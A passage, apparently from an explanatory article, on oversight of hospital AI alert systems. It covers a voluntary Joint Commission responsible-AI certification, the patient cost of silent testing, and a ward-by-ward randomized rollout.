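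Hospitals still face limited outside pressure to pay for oversight. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026 that covers governance, monitoring and staff training, according to HIT Consultant. The certification is voluntary, so a hospital that can't afford the work can skip it and still use the alerts.

Delaying an alert for a silent test is a serious problem if the alert saves lives, because patients who deteriorate during the test don't benefit from it. The delay does less harm if the hospital already has a working alert and keeps it running during the test. After a short silent test, a hospital can also launch the new alert one ward at a time, in random order. Some patients then get it early, and the hospital can learn what would have happened without it from the wards that don't have it yet.
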